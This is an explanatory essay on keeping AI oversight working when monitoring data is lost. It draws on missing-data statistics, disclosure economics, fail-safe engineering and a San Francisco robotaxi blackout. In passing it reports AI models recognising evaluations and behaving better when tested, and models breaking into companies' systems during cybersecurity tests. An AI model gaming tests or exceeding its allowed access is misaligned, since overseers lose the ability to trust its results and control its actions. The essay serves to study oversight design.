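# Designing AI Oversight That Still Works When Monitoring Data Is Lost

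## The data AI oversight depends on and how it is lost

AI oversight means checking what AI systems can do, watching what they do once people use them, and stepping in when the risk grows too large. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, test and monitor their own systems. Government bodies and independent evaluators check some of that work. Automated monitors, often AI models themselves, read far more text than any human staff could. None of them can observe risk directly, so they rely on data as a proxy for it.

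An indicator is a regularly produced piece of information that an oversight decision depends on. A blackout is a period when an indicator is missing, late or no longer valid, whatever the cause. For frontier AI, the main indicators are evaluation results, incident reports and compute telemetry.

### Three indicators

Evaluations test what a model can do, such as help a novice make a pathogen, and what it tends to do, such as deceive its users or cheat on a task. Developers run most evaluations, and outside groups and government institutes run some. Developers first use the results to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. With each release, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a system card that describes the model and its test results. It also publishes a broader risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model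 actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

Outside evaluators often get the results second-hand. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was based only on Anthropic's internal version of its August 2026 report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. It redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future, but for that review METR depended on Anthropic for both the data and permission to publish.

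Leading Chinese AI companies hardly have a schedule for publishing safety test results. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of the models. Only nine models had results by launch day, when they could still have informed a customer's choice. The companies may have run other tests without publishing the results.

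Incident reports cover what happens after the tests, when a system harms someone or nearly does. Developers and the businesses that deploy their models write the formal reports and send them to regulators, under legal deadlines that run from 24 hours to 15 days. Less formal reports come from users, journalists and public databases. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects cases from the news. A typical entry, OECD's *Major Outage Disrupts Anthropic's Claude AI Services* (2026), consists of an AI-written summary of a service failure on 23 June and a note on why the event counts as an incident or a hazard. Regulators use incident reports to decide what to investigate and what to order fixed. Over time, the reports also help lawmakers find gaps in the rules.

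This second indicator is incomplete even under normal conditions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for recording near misses with AI, though other high-risk fields record them routinely. It also cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Because incident reports arrive at no fixed rate, a month without any may mean that the month was safe or that the reporting channel is broken.

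Compute telemetry is data on where AI chips are, who uses them and how much computation they perform. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computation, so the amount gives a rough indication of what a model might be able to do before it is finished and can be tested. Chip makers, data centre operators, cloud companies and developers hold these data, and governments are the main recipients. How often governments receive data depends on the scheme. A developer may file one declaration when a training run passes a threshold, while under some proposals the chips would send data at fixed intervals.

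Regulators can use data on computation to decide which developers the rules cover. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, discusses thresholds measured in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Such a threshold can determine which developers must disclose information, undergo outside assessment or report incidents. The report calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". Governments also need to know whether chips have reached buyers whom export rules exclude. The three indicators are linked, because a regulator that loses track of computation may not know that a developer owes it evaluation results.

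### Five ways to lose an indicator

The most ordinary cause of data loss is a technical outage. From November 2025 to February 2026, OpenAI lost part of the audit logs of its developer platform without noticing. These logs record actions such as creating an access key or adding a user, and customers rely on them for investigations and compliance. Engineers had split one large service into several smaller ones, and one of the new services lacked a setting it needed to publish its log entries, so it dropped them. A second, unrelated fault had disrupted monitoring of the same logging path. OpenAI had no alarm for a fall in the volume of entries, and customers eventually noticed the loss. The company opened an incident at 16:47 on 19 February and had a fix running by 19:04.

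OpenAI has since added monitoring for unexpected drops in log volume and begun rebuilding what it can, but the record of who performed each action is permanently lost for the affected entries. An investigator would have to rely on audit logs like these to write an incident report.

A longer outage at Anthropic disabled both a safeguard and the logging that would have shown it was off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a flag intended for internal use switched off the logging and the filters meant to stop the company's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Both were off from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors chat with the models and rate them. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic could reconstruct events only because the raw transcripts survived. It had a model reread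 every human message, which produced 1,197 high-risk transcripts, nearly all from the company's own teams or from deliberate attack exercises. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company has closed the gap, but it now thinks similar gaps are more likely to exist.

Sometimes the data exist, but the party being overseen holds them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of real companies during cybersecurity tests in which a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the open internet. In a letter dated 10 August, members of the US Congress complained that the company had "yet to release the relevant logs" (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). In a follow-up letter, Casar's office asked again whether anyone had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, and whose job it was to read the network logs, if there were any.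 Anthropic's earlier reply had not addressed this question.

Outsiders now have more information than they had in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, analyses the transcripts and adds a fourth incident, from January. The company's first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set that also involved internet access, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. A much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, found nothing else as serious. The lawmakers had also asked about network logs, which are a separate record from these transcripts of what the models did. But "withholding" is only partly the right word, because in July Anthropic had not yet found the fourth incident and could not have disclosed it. Lawmakers outside the company cannot easily tell whether it is refusing to share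 information or does not know about it.

Data can also fail silently, arriving on schedule but no longer measuring what people think it measures. One form of this is saturation, where a model scores so close to full marks that even a much better successor can barely score higher. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's clearest evaluations had saturated and no longer registered gains in capability. By then, Anthropic had an unreleased model that it considered noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the measured improvement on the company's broader capability index was about 1.5 points, with wide error bars.

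Harder tests can fix saturation, at least for a while, but evaluation awareness is a worse problem. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than it would in real use, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that this is more common than the company believes. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that more disclosure does not help here. A regulator can force a company to reveal how its product works, but if the model games the test, the regulator can have all the files and still have a misleading score. Rost offers the wider pattern as a hypothesis based on one analyst's ratings of six cases, but this particular point seems hard to dispute. The extent of the problem is also hard to know because some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, according to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

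Fourth, data can be lost without any fault or concealment when a government repeals the duty to report or cuts the money or staff that support it. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers of the largest models to tell the federal government about their training runs and safety test results. It also required owners of large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, ending that federal basis for collecting evaluation results and compute telemetry. Since August 2026 the administration has had its own framework for reviewing models before release, which Techdirt's *Trump’s AI Framework Is So Bad They Won’t Show You* (2026) describes as more or less the 2023 plan again. But the framework is voluntary, and its text is secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it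 restored any of the old reports.

That secrecy is also a blackout, caused by the overseer. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House announced the framework was finished but would not disclose its contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use them. Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. According to Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group complains that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get access, with no oversight from Congress or the public. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework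 has been partly revealed*.

In a letter of 30 October, reported in early November, the government then refused to release any of the remaining records, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises an accompanying index, which covers 30 records and 60 pages. Seven of those pages are the framework, dated 31 July, and another seven are a draft executive order. The rest are messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release. The government cited national security for both the framework and the messages. It also cited commercial confidentiality for the messages, because the names came from companies' customer lists. No court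 ruling on those grounds has come to light, and the framework remains secret.

Some of this secrecy is defensible. A developer that knows the exact test questions can train its model to pass them, and customer lists are ordinary business secrets. But these reasons do not obviously justify withholding which models the framework applies to, what a company agrees to when it takes part, or what happens if a model does badly. The government may have excellent data, but others who have decisions to make, such as state or foreign regulators, cannot tell whether a model on the market did well in the review, did badly or never went through it.

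### Graceful degradation

Graceful degradation means losing function in planned steps as information drops away, instead of carrying on unchanged or collapsing at once. Suppose a car's fuel gauge sticks at half full. A sensible driver who knows that a full tank lasts 600 kilometres refuels every 300, avoids empty roads at night and books a repair for Friday. If the gauge still sticks on Saturday, the driver leaves the car at home. A driver who keeps trusting the gauge runs out of fuel on the motorway, and one who stops driving immediately misses a week of work waiting for a mechanic.

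In February 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the danger from its models as very low. Nobody knew that the filters and logs on its contractor platforms were still off. Anthropic has since revised the rating to low. Because a gap like this can go unnoticed, any plan for handling lost monitoring data has to begin with a way to detect the loss.

Halting every AI system when monitoring data is lost would harm the people who rely on those systems. The failure of Claude on 23 June disrupted work for users around the world, and according to the OECD entry, people increasingly depend on AI assistants for critical tasks. An overseer that shut systems down over every late report would also come under heavy pressure to accept bad data. OpenAI halted only part of its work after a security incident in the summer of 2026. According to the follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar,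 it quarantined the research model involved and delayed its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards.

Rost treats graceful degradation as a requirement on institutions as well as machines, and looks for redundancy and the absence of any single point of failure. Redundancy makes blackouts rarer and smaller, but it does not settle who must do what, and by when, once an indicator is lost. A car's driver can draw up a plan and carry it out alone, whereas an evaluation result passes from the developer that runs the test to an evaluator and perhaps on to a regulator. When the result fails to arrive, each of them can reasonably wait for the others to act.

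## What silence is evidence of

When an expected incident report doesn't arrive, the overseer has to interpret its absence before deciding what to do. There may have been no incident, the developer may have missed one, the reporting system may have failed, or someone may have chosen not to send the report. The overseer sees the same thing in each case, so any conclusion has to rest on why the report is missing.

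### How data go missing

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) examined when an analyst can ignore the process that removed some of the data. That depends largely on whether a value's absence is related to the value itself.

*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* uses a weighing scale to illustrate three ways data can go missing. If the batteries run out, every reading is equally likely to be lost. The data are "missing completely at random", and the analyst has fewer readings but no distortion. If the scale fails more often on soft surfaces, and the analyst knows which surface each object stood on, the data are "missing at random". The name is confusing because the failures follow a pattern, but on any one type of surface they are unrelated to weight, so the analyst can correct for them. If the scale fails more often on heavy objects, the data are "missing not at random", and the average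 of the surviving readings is too low.

Suppose a regulator asks every business that uses an AI system for a monthly safety report, and small businesses skip it more often because they have no compliance staff. If small businesses that had incidents are no more likely to skip the report than small businesses that didn't, the data are missing at random. The regulator can then estimate the incident rate among small businesses from those that replied, and weight that group by its share of all businesses when calculating the overall rate.

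Suppose a test of a model's hacking ability crashes whenever an attempt runs for many hours. Stronger models keep going for longer, so the crashes remove the best scores, and the remaining ones understate what the model can do. These data are missing not at random, even though nobody concealed anything. A developer that publishes only its flattering results deliberately causes the same kind of distortion.

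An overseer cannot tell from the surviving data which kind of gap it is facing. Conclusions from incomplete data rest on "subjective, untestable assumptions" about the missing values, according to the National Academies' *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010). The overseer can investigate the cause of the gap, or work out how much the conclusion changes under different assumptions.

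### How far silence should move an estimate

Suppose the chance of a serious incident in any quarter is 10%, and the overseer hears nothing. Bayes' rule gives the new estimate:

odds of an incident after silence = odds before × (chance of silence if there was an incident ÷ chance of silence if there was none)

The prior odds are 1 to 9. Everything else depends on what the overseer assumes about the reporting channel. We assume in the table that nobody files false alarms.

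| Assumption | Chance of silence after an incident | Chance of silence without one | Chance of an incident, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The channel works and catches 90% of incidents | 10% | 100% | 1.1% |
| The channel is dead | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| The developer tends to stop reporting after an incident | 60% | 10% | 40% |

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 quarters have an incident. A working channel misses 10 of the incidents and is silent in the 900 safe quarters, so 10 of its 910 silent quarters had an incident. A dead channel is silent in all 1,000 quarters, so the overseer learns nothing from its silence. In the third case, a developer's regular reports stop altogether. This happens in 60 of the quarters with an incident and 90 of those without, so 60 of the 150 stoppages follow an incident.

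The same empty inbox can therefore justify an estimate of 1% or 40%. An overseer who doesn't know which row applies can weight the rows by how likely each one is. If there is a 20% chance that the channel isn't working, and it otherwise catches 90% of incidents, a silent quarter lowers the chance of an incident to about 3%.

When serious incidents are rare, waiting is a poor way to discover a dead channel, because a working channel would often be silent too. If the chance that the channel is dead starts at 20%, it rises to only about 22% after one silent quarter and about 27% after a silent year.

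Unreliable systems also make it easier for a developer to hide incidents. Suppose the developer in the third row still stops reporting after 60% of incidents, but its systems are so poor that reports also stop in half of the safe quarters. A stoppage then raises the estimated chance of an incident from 10% to only about 12%.

### Why silence might give the game away

An argument from economics suggests that this problem should solve itself. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller cannot lie but can be vague. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have earned more by promising at least seven. If the box has no label, they conclude that it is empty. A seller who expects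 this reasoning does best by labeling the box with the true number.

The same logic applies to a group of developers with safety scores from 0 to 100. The developer with 100 publishes its score. Everyone then knows that the silent developers scored lower, so the developer with 99 publishes to avoid being mistaken for a worse one, and then the developer with 98 does the same. This continues until only the developer with the worst score is silent, and everyone can infer its score from its silence.

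*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result in a "persuasion game", with a regulated firm facing its regulator as one example. The regulator adopts "extreme skepticism" and the firm discloses everything. If this held for AI, a separate duty to disclose would add little to a law against lying.

This conclusion doesn't hold yet. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry, and leading Chinese companies publish safety results for few of their models. At least one of the argument's premises must therefore be false, and several look doubtful.

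Grossman assumes that disclosure takes almost no money or effort, and contrasts it with a doctor who would have to put a patient through years of medical school to explain a contribution to ulcer research. Disclosing a full safety evaluation is closer to explaining the ulcer research than to reporting a count of apples. Publishing the evaluation can also expose test questions or security flaws, and an incident report can lead to a lawsuit. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that developers can collect comprehensive data about incidents in their own systems but have poor incentives to share some of their findings.

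Readers must also be able to check what they are told, but an outsider usually needs the developer's cooperation to repeat a test on an unreleased model. Even an accurately reported score may mislead if the model recognised that it was being tested.

The argument also requires the seller to know the truth, and the buyers to know that the seller knows it. Milgrom makes this explicit by assuming that the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". AI overseers can rarely verify this. Suppose 100 developers have one model each, half of the models are unsafe, and half of the developers have tested theirs. The 25 with good results publish. Of the 75 that stay silent, 25 have a bad result and 50 have no result at all, and half of those 50 models are unsafe. Silence therefore raises the probability that a developer's model is unsafe from one-half to two-thirds, but a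 reader who assumed that every silent developer had an unsafe model would be wrong about 25 of them. Worse, a developer that expects a bad result can skip the test and have nothing to disclose.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those reported. This seems a fair way to read a system card with only a few safety results, provided the reader knows how many tests the developer ran.

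Finally, the developer has to care what the reader concludes. A seller of apples loses money when buyers suspect the box is empty, but a developer may lose nothing when a regulator with no power to act suspects its model is unsafe. One way to give that suspicion consequences is a penalty default, a rule that applies when evidence is missing and disadvantages the better-informed party.

### Readers are too trusting

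Even if all of this held, readers would still need to be suspicious enough of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple two-player laboratory game. A sender held private information and could disclose or withhold it, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender provided. The researchers also asked both players what they believed about each other.

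The senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, which they predicted correctly on average. The receivers mostly acted on their stated beliefs, but many were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

Suppose scores from 1 to 5 are equally likely, and senders hide every 1 and 2. The hidden scores average 1.5, but a receiver who treats silence as neutral guesses 3, twice that average. A sender with a 2 therefore benefits from staying silent, because the receiver's guess is higher than the real score.

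Professional regulators may well be more wary of silence than participants in an experiment. But the condition about feedback should worry them, because they seldom learn afterwards what a silent company knew. The company, meanwhile, can see how regulators responded the last time it stayed silent and adjust how much it withholds.

### Making silence readable

The simplest remedy is a compulsory "nothing to report" return. On a fixed date, a named person signs a statement that the company looked for incidents and found none, so regulators can tell a missing return from a quarter without incidents. Machines can do the same with a heartbeat, a signal sent at fixed intervals whose absence triggers an alarm. To conceal an incident, a company that could previously just say nothing would now have to sign a false statement or visibly miss the deadline.

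A "nothing to report" return is only as reliable as the search behind it. After its first scan of test transcripts, Anthropic could have signed one in good faith, wrongly stating that it had no further break-ins to report. The return should therefore describe which records the company searched, how it searched them and which ones it lacked. Sidhu and colleagues propose that people filing an initial incident report mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown. The same marks would suit these returns, since a company whose logs were off for part of the quarter could not honestly put "known".

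The overseer also needs the detection rate, the share of real incidents that the channel catches. The overseer can estimate it by planting harmless fake incidents and counting how many the channel reports. If it reports 18 out of 20, the best estimate is 90%, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be as low as 68%. At that rate, silence would lower the 10% chance of an incident to about 3.4%, rather than 1.1%. Fake incidents may also be easier to detect than real ones, which would make the estimate too high.

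Existing records can provide a rough check. In the cloud services analysis that Sidhu and colleagues cite, automated monitors reported at most 61.7% of the incidents. If a channel relied only on such monitors and they caught that share of serious incidents, silence would lower the chance of one only to about 4%. The true chance is probably higher, because the analysis omits incidents that nobody noticed.

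Frequent minor reports help too, because an overseer notices quickly when they stop. Suppose a working channel carries about three near misses a month, arriving at random. It would have an empty month only about 5% of the time, so one empty month would raise the chance that the channel is dead from 20% to about 83%. In the earlier example, a whole year without a serious incident raised that chance only to 27%.

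Clinics in the World Health Organization's polio programme report regularly on sudden limb paralysis in children, even when they have seen no cases. Causes other than polio produce at least one such case a year for every 100,000 children under 15, so a region that reports none probably has poor surveillance. AI oversight has no comparable background rate for checking whether a lack of reports reflects poor monitoring.

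### What a low incident count means

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026) that a raw count of publicly reported incidents depends on how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. If use triples and the rate of harm per use stays the same, the number of harms also triples. But if the share of harms reported falls from 30% to 10% over the same period, the count doesn't change.

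A rising incident count is also hard to interpret. The Stanford AI Index, an annual survey of the field, recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026). That paper calls such figures severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents and the law requires reports only above a high threshold of harm. It also takes the increase as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can assure its safety. That may be true, but the counts alone can't show it, because wider use or more press interest would also raise them.

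The databases rely on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed in US securities filings. OpenAI, which is outside the main sample because it is private, is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. This could reflect OpenAI's conduct, its number of users or its fame. When a company's filings did not disclose the relevant risk, the researchers also could not tell whether the incident had cost the company nothing or had a cost that it did not report.

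Slow or private harms are easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that its method favours acute, legally visible and alarming events. None of the cases includes a child's own account. The study may also overcount some incidents, because different databases may record related events separately.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) observes that counts of banned accounts and of reports to child protection bodies also partly reflect how much a company invests in detection tools. A regulator that ranked companies by such counts would penalise the ones that look hardest for harm.

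Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a US user's thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. One database held two matching entries for 2024, representing two cases. For 2025 it held 12 entries, representing between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 were individual cases. The thousands came from the other six, which were three reports of safety tests and three composite accounts, one of which drew on an OpenAI statement about its users. More than two such conversations almost certainly took place in 2024. The researchers treat the database figure as a minimum and look for other evidence of the total.

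They also prefer trends to totals, because a constant bias distorts a trend less. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says underreporting is probably growing, because individual incidents attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. If so, harm could rise while the count falls, and year-to-year comparisons would not reveal the rise. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or experts cannot agree on a range.

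## Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational systems

Once an overseer concludes that an indicator is really missing, someone has to decide what happens to the AI system it covers. Engineers face the same choice when a machine loses a part or a sensor, and they sort the options into fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational. They haven't always agreed on what these terms mean. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2022) found in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* that some car engineers used "fail-operational" for a system that keeps full function after a fault, while others used it for one that keeps just enough function to reach a safe stop. The paper's definitions remove this overlap, and the researchers expect the definitions to work outside the car industry too.

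### What the terms mean

The definitions start from the safe state, a "state in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk". Some risk remains, but below a threshold that people accept. The definitions also consider whether the system still performs its function after a fault, and how well. To judge how well, Stolte and colleagues compare the performance available after the fault with nominal performance, which is what engineers expect when nothing is wrong.

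| After a fault, the system is | Safe state? | Function | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | Continues | Nominal or better |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Continues | Below nominal |
| Fail-safe | Yes | Stops | None |
| Fail-unsafe | No | May continue or stop | Any |

A railway signal that turns red when its circuit breaks is fail-safe. It can no longer show drivers that the line is clear, but the trains stop. Many cars have a fail-degraded "limp home" mode, in which a faulty engine runs only at reduced speed so the driver can finish the trip. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its designers duplicate the controls. If either set can fly the plane as well as both together, the plane is fail-operational when one set breaks, though it then has no backup for the next failure.

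A component and the system that contains it can fall into different classes. Stolte and colleagues describe a car steered by two electric motors, with no mechanical link to the steering wheel. When motor A develops a fault, it applies no force, so motor A is fail-safe. If motor B can supply all the force the specification requires, the steering as a whole is fail-operational. If motor B supplies less than that but enough to drive safely, the steering is fail-degraded. If motor B is too weak even for that, the steering is fail-unsafe, even though motor A is still fail-safe. Similarly, an automated monitor that shuts down cleanly when its input is corrupt may be fail-safe as a component, while the model it was monitoring keeps running unmonitored.

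These classes also apply only to the faults that someone has considered. Car engineers often assume one fault at a time, and a system that handles any single fault may fail badly when two coincide. To call a whole system fail-safe, an engineer would have to know every possible combination of faults, which Stolte and colleagues call "challenging to say the least". They also wonder whether faults in real, complex systems can be divided into separate items. That doubt seems even stronger for AI. A lost log is a discrete fault, but a model that gradually gets better at recognising tests has no clear moment of failure. A developer that calls its oversight fail-safe should therefore say which losses of data the claim covers.

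### Why a stopped car may not be safe

Engineers of automated vehicles often aim for a minimal risk condition, which is weaker than a safe state. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, describes it as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The definition doesn't specify how low the risk has to be. Stopping in the fast lane of a motorway may be less dangerous than driving on without cameras but still far too dangerous.

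In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to cars that a person steers over a wireless link. Several of them had earlier simulated such a car losing its connection on a city street and braking in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied how hard the car braked and how quickly the following vehicle reacted, and concluded that this fallback can be unsafe. Because nobody can guarantee the connection, Brettin, Salem and colleagues propose allowing remote driving only where the car could bring itself to an adequate stop without it. Similarly, it seems wise to check what an AI system could do without a monitor before relying on one.

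The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued for years that the standard should set a minimum requirement for the minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith cites a power cut in San Francisco as an example of why.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis there, told California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

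Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers stop and take turns, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a person at a remote centre before it goes, and it waits until someone answers. Waymo had introduced these checks "out of an abundance of caution" early in its deployment, and they had worked during smaller outages.

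At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars stood at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking cars or calling them back. Between noon and 11 p.m., its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the area, though Waymo notes that some had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In over 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that, according to city officials, people had to move more than 60 cars by hand.

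A small share of stops did serious damage. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after meeting a disabled Waymo. Another Waymo blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The largest number came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service, which stopped new rides but did not clear the cars already in the road.

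Waymo's account and the city's don't fully match. Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours, but at about 2:20 p.m. firefighters at the burning substation had to move one that was blocking traffic. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders moved its cars, while the city had documented at least four. The city cautions that its staff were too busy to record everything, and that it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

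By February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). Suppose each assistant can answer one request a minute. They can keep up with 60 requests a minute, but at 80 the backlog grows by about ten cars a minute and reaches nearly 100 after ten minutes. The stopped cars then slow the traffic around them, which probably leads to more requests. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suspects that a system that treats each car as independent will struggle to untangle them.

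Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert quoted by Fortune, called the episode an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

A response that is safe for one unit can be unsafe when every unit makes it at the same time. If one driverless car waits at a dark intersection, other drivers can go around it and someone will soon answer its request. If hundreds wait at once, they block the road and their requests go unanswered. AI developers have this problem on a larger scale, because all copies of a model may depend on the same monitor. Suppose a model refers sensitive requests to a human reviewer whenever the monitor is down. This works well if one customer loses the connection, but if the monitor itself fails, every customer's sensitive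 requests reach the reviewers at once.

Waymo's last resort, having firefighters and police move its cars, was also under strain. The company and city officials agreed at a hearing that it depended heavily on this help, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The blackout increased the need for help while making responders less available, as the fire department received 58% more calls than usual that day.

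Waymo can now notify its whole fleet of a regional power outage, so cars at unlit traffic lights don't need to send requests. It has also added an alert for a sudden rise in requests. In April 2026, California adopted rules that require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to direct cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The state can also limit a company's fleet size when safety requires it. San Francisco had asked for planning requirements that increase with fleet size.

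These changes haven't solved the general problem. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that on 4 July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours. When heavy rain was forecast for 18 November, Waymo reduced its fleet in advance and then paused service at around 11 a.m. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that one car blocked a flooded intersection and another was disabled. Waymo's response to the storm was much closer to graceful degradation, though a storm gives more warning than a substation fire.

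### When stopping is the right response

"When monitoring is lost, stop the system" sounds like the obvious cautious rule. It depends on three premises:

1. A safe state exists.
2. The operator can reach it from the system's present condition.
3. Stopping costs less than running blind.

All three usually hold for a training run. The developer saves a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and stops the chips. The stored model takes no actions, and the developer controls the machines, so it can stop the run quickly. If the chips cost $2 million a day, a three-day pause wastes $6 million, but no customer depends on the unfinished model. OpenAI's decision to delay its largest planned run after the security incident in the summer suggests that a developer can bear this kind of cost at least once.

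Stopping a training run doesn't remove every risk. Someone could still steal the stored weights, and stopping doesn't undo anything the model did while it had internet access. Earlier copies that staff already use will keep running unless someone stops them separately. A developer whose rivals are still training also has a strong incentive to decide that its remaining logs are good enough to continue.

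A harder case would be a hospital network's model that reads scans and moves urgent cases up the queue. If the hospitals still have enough radiologists to sort the queue themselves, switching off the model is a safe state, though a slower one. If they have cut those jobs, switching it off is unsafe because urgent patients are left waiting.

The balance of harms also changes with time. Suppose that withdrawing the model would seriously harm two patients a day through delays. Suppose also that each day without monitoring brings a 5% chance that a hidden fault begins, and that the fault then seriously harms ten patients a day until monitoring returns. On the first day, the expected harm from running the model unmonitored is 0.05 × 10, or half a patient, so the hospitals should keep it. By the fifth day, the chance that a fault has begun is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The expected harm is now 2.3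 patients a day, so withdrawing the model is better. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a general pattern in which it may be right to keep a model running through a short blackout but not a long one.

The hospitals also have options between these two. They could keep using the model to sort scans but add no new uses, and have radiologists check a random sample every day to replace part of the lost monitoring. Meanwhile, they could bring back staff, then withdraw the model one department at a time. If a developer switched it off everywhere on the same evening, every hospital would need more radiologists at once, much as Waymo's cars turned to the same 70 or so assistants when the traffic lights went dark.

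A model that defenders use against cyberattacks has already been disabled. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order followed a reported way around the models' safeguards, not a loss of monitoring data, but stopping the models would have had similar effects in either case. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), so it disabled both models for everyone.

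Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They worried that defenders would lose a tool for finding and fixing flaws. Attackers could turn to open-source or foreign models or to older techniques, as The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* points out. For defenders, switching the model off does not create a safe state, because the attacks continue.

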